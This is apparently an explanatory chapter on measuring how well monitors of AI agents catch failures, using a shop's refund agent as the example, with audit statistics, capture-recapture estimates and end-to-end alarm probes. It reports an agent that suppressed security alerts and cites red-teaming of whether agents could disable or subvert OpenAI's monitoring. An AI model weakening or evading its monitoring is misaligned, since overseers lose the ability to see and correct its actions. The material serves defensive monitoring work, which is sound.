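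Some failures become visible only when someone compares two runs. To find out whether the refund agent treats customers differently by postcode, the shop can submit the same request twice and change only the postcode. In Xu's experiments, using the same comparison rule, models scored 50.4%, practically chance, when they had to imagine the second run and 90.0% when they had a real one. For such failures, the shop would gain more from running pairs of requests than from buying a better judge.

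### Auditing runs that raised no alarm

Injected faults show what a monitor can catch. To look for failures it has missed, the shop audits a random sample of runs that raised no alarm. An employee compares each run with the order, the written policy and the payment record.

Suppose she audits 300 runs, which takes 25 hours at five minutes a run, and finds no failures. By the rule of three, up to 3/300 = 1% of such runs could still be failures, or about 96 a day. If the monitor catches eight failures a day, its detection rate could be anywhere from 8/(8 + 96), about 8%, to 100%.

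To show that the monitor catches at least half of all failures, she would have to lower the limit to eight missed failures a day. She would need to audit 3,600 runs without finding a failure, which would take 300 hours. The shop can get more from 300 audits by choosing the runs where a mistake costs most. If all 300 come from the most expensive 2% of refunds, the 1% limit corresponds to about two missed failures a day in that group, but the result applies only to those refunds.

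Auditors also miss failures. If the employee recognises 80% of them, her 300 runs count as only 240 and the limit rises to 1.25%. Colleagues can measure the share she recognises by hiding a few known bad refunds in the sample.

People often find problems that automated judges miss. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compares a judge with human review of live conversations in which agents handle transactions. The automated process caught 22% of the problem patterns that people confirmed in one batch, about 0% in another, and roughly 18% overall. One review found 14 more patterns, several of which were old problems that had returned after a fix and that the judge had missed again.

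These figures count patterns, so a problem that occurs once has the same weight as one that occurs a thousand times. The 18% is also only a rough guide because the batches used different units. The human reviewers may have missed patterns too, so the judge's share of all problems could be even lower.

The shop could have a judge audit all 9,600 runs, but it should not treat the verdicts as the truth. Suppose one run in 1,000 fails, and the judge flags 55% of failures and 5% of healthy runs, as Dubey's judge did. It flags 5.05% of all runs, which is about fifty times the real failure rate. If the shop knows the judge's error rates, it can correct for them:

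`failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)`

This gives (0.0505 − 0.05)/(0.55 − 0.05) = 0.1%, the right answer. But if the shop believed the false-alarm rate was 4.8% instead of 5%, it would get 0.5%, five times too high. Measuring the false-alarm rate precisely enough would take tens of thousands of human checks.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) compares ways of combining a small human-labelled sample with many judge labels. An estimate from the judge's labels alone is precise but biased by the judge's errors. Using only the human labels avoids that bias but makes the estimate imprecise. Combining them helps most when failures are fairly common, because at one failure in 1,000 runs, a human-labelled sample of a few hundred will usually contain no failures.

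### Estimating missed failures from two detectors

The capture–recapture formula, which the shop could use to estimate missing runs, also works for missed failures. Suppose that in one month the monitor finds 40 confirmed failures, a comparison with the payment records finds 25, and ten are on both lists. The monitor found ten of the other method's 25, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all failures, the total is

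`40 × 25 / 10 = 100`

The two methods together found 40 + 25 − 10 = 55 failures, so they missed an estimated 45. The estimate is rough because the methods had only ten failures in common. Even if chance were the only source of error, the total could be anywhere from about 60 to 130.

The formula assumes that a failure which one detector catches is no easier than average for the other. Dubey's experiments allow a test of this assumption, because he injected 1,002 failures and therefore knew the true total. He ran two monitors on them, the echo-state monitor and a memoryless one that scores each step separately:

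| | Memoryless monitor caught it | Memoryless monitor missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Echo-state monitor caught it** | 372 | 273 |
| **Echo-state monitor missed it** | 57 | 300 |

The echo-state monitor caught 645 failures and the memoryless one caught 429, including 372 that both caught. The capture-recapture formula therefore estimates 645 × 429 / 372 = 744 failures in total, which would mean that neither monitor caught 42 of them, but the actual number was 300.

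The estimate is too low because the two monitors tend to miss the same failures. The echo-state monitor caught 87% of the failures that the memoryless monitor caught, but only 48% of those it missed. Both monitors read the same telemetry and learn from healthy runs, so both miss any failure that leaves the telemetry normal.

Detectors that work differently are a better pair, but they can cause the opposite error. Dubey's LLM judge was good at catching changes of goal, and his monitor at catching corrupted context. Two detectors like these catch few of the same failures, which makes the estimated total too high. The shop can reduce both errors by estimating each type of failure separately.

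Agreement between two language models is doubtful evidence, even if the models come from different companies. Xu had two leading models review an early version of the benchmark, and both approved it. A sign test, which checks whether differences go in one direction more often than chance would explain, then revealed a bias that both models had missed and that invalidated three of the results. The probability of such a pattern arising by chance was about one in 37,000.

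### Comparing alarms with staff reports

In March 2026, OpenAI said that the monitor for its internal coding agents had flagged every problem that employees reported independently, along with some they had not reported. Comparing a monitor's flags with such reports takes little effort and tests the monitor on failures that occurred naturally, but the strength of the test depends on the number of reports. If there were ten and the monitor caught all of them, its detection rate for the kind of problem employees report would be at least 74% at 95% confidence.

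However, people report only what they notice. Suppose the shop's agent gets ten refunds wrong in one day. It refuses four valid refunds and pays six customers too much, and only the four customers who were refused complain. If the monitor flags the four refusals and none of the overpayments, it matches 100% of the complaints but catches only 40% of the failures.

A match also does not show that the alarm came in time. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the system reviewed sessions after they had ended, too late to stop any action in them.

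A reported problem that the monitor did not flag is more informative than one it did flag, because it proves a miss and provides a natural failure for future tests. The shop can collect more of these by having people look at results regularly. Wu sets aside 30 minutes a week to read the assistant's output as a user would, with no programming allowed. He also had a language model criticise the previous day's output. It found real problems but also had faults, one of which led it to report a complete message as cut off.

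### Probing the whole alarm path

A monitor can stop working a month after passing every test. Malformed text crashed a program that monitored Wu's assistant, and the program stayed down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it. Wu has since added a heartbeat file, and a separate job checks the file's age.

A heartbeat shows that the monitor is running, and an end-to-end probe also shows that it can still raise an alarm. Every hour, the shop could run a test refund that skips the policy check, and require the alarm to reach the paging service within ten minutes. If the alarm didn't arrive, a separate program would alert staff by another route. A dead monitor would then go unnoticed for little more than an hour instead of a week.

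The path ends with a person, but staff would learn to ignore the pager if they got 24 test calls a day. Most probes can therefore stop at the paging service. Once a week, at a random time, one could go through to the person on call without being marked as a test. The shop would then have about 50 response times a year to show how long an alarm takes to reach someone, for example at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, which tests of the detector can't measure.

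The shop has to mark its probes to exclude them from its failure counts, and the monitor must not be able to read the mark. A successful probe tests only one type of failure and one route. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* describes an agent that suppressed security alerts in October 2026 because it interpreted an instruction not to send Slack messages as applying to them. Only a probe that used the same alerts would have revealed the problem.

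Red-teaming goes further, because people search for ways to defeat the monitor. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists it alongside tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits of current traffic. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), Rein and Kaufman describe three weeks of this work in July and August. They estimated how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and examined whether an agent could disable or subvert the monitoring.

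Each vulnerability found in the exercise proves that a gap exists, but the number found does not give a detection rate, and finding none would not prove that there are none. The exercise also covered only the system as it stood on 21 July, without the changes OpenAI was already making.

### What a monitoring report should state

Rein and Kaufman had access to OpenAI's internal code, the monitor's prompts and settings, and internal documents for their estimates, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Their 61-page report went to OpenAI's staff. Most outsiders will never have such access and depend on what a company publishes. A company has good reason to keep its monitor's prompts secret, since they could help someone evade it, but publishing rates and sample sizes would reveal much less.

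For the refund agent, a useful monthly report would contain the following:

| What the report states | Example |
|---|---|
| Population, period and versions | All payments by the agent in September, about 9,940 a day according to the payment provider; one model and one set of tools throughout |
| Coverage and depth | 87% of payments left a span; the phone desk sent no telemetry; the shop stored tool results for 5% of website runs |
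| Detection rate for each type of failure, and how the shop tested it | Double payments: 20 of 20 injected cases; wrong refusals: 0 of 20; false confirmations: not tested |
| False-alarm rate and the origin of the threshold | 1% of healthy runs; threshold set in August from 299 runs that staff had checked |
| Alarms and what became of them | 3,120 alarms, of which staff confirmed 240 as failures |
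| Audit of runs without an alarm | 300 random runs with no failure found; the auditor recognised 8 of 10 hidden failures, so up to 1.25% of runs could be missed failures |
| Alarm path | 702 of 720 hourly probes raised an alarm, and the other 18 fell within one outage; staff answered all four weekly test calls, the slowest after 11 minutes |
| Who did the testing | The team that built the monitor; nobody outside the shop has repeated the tests |
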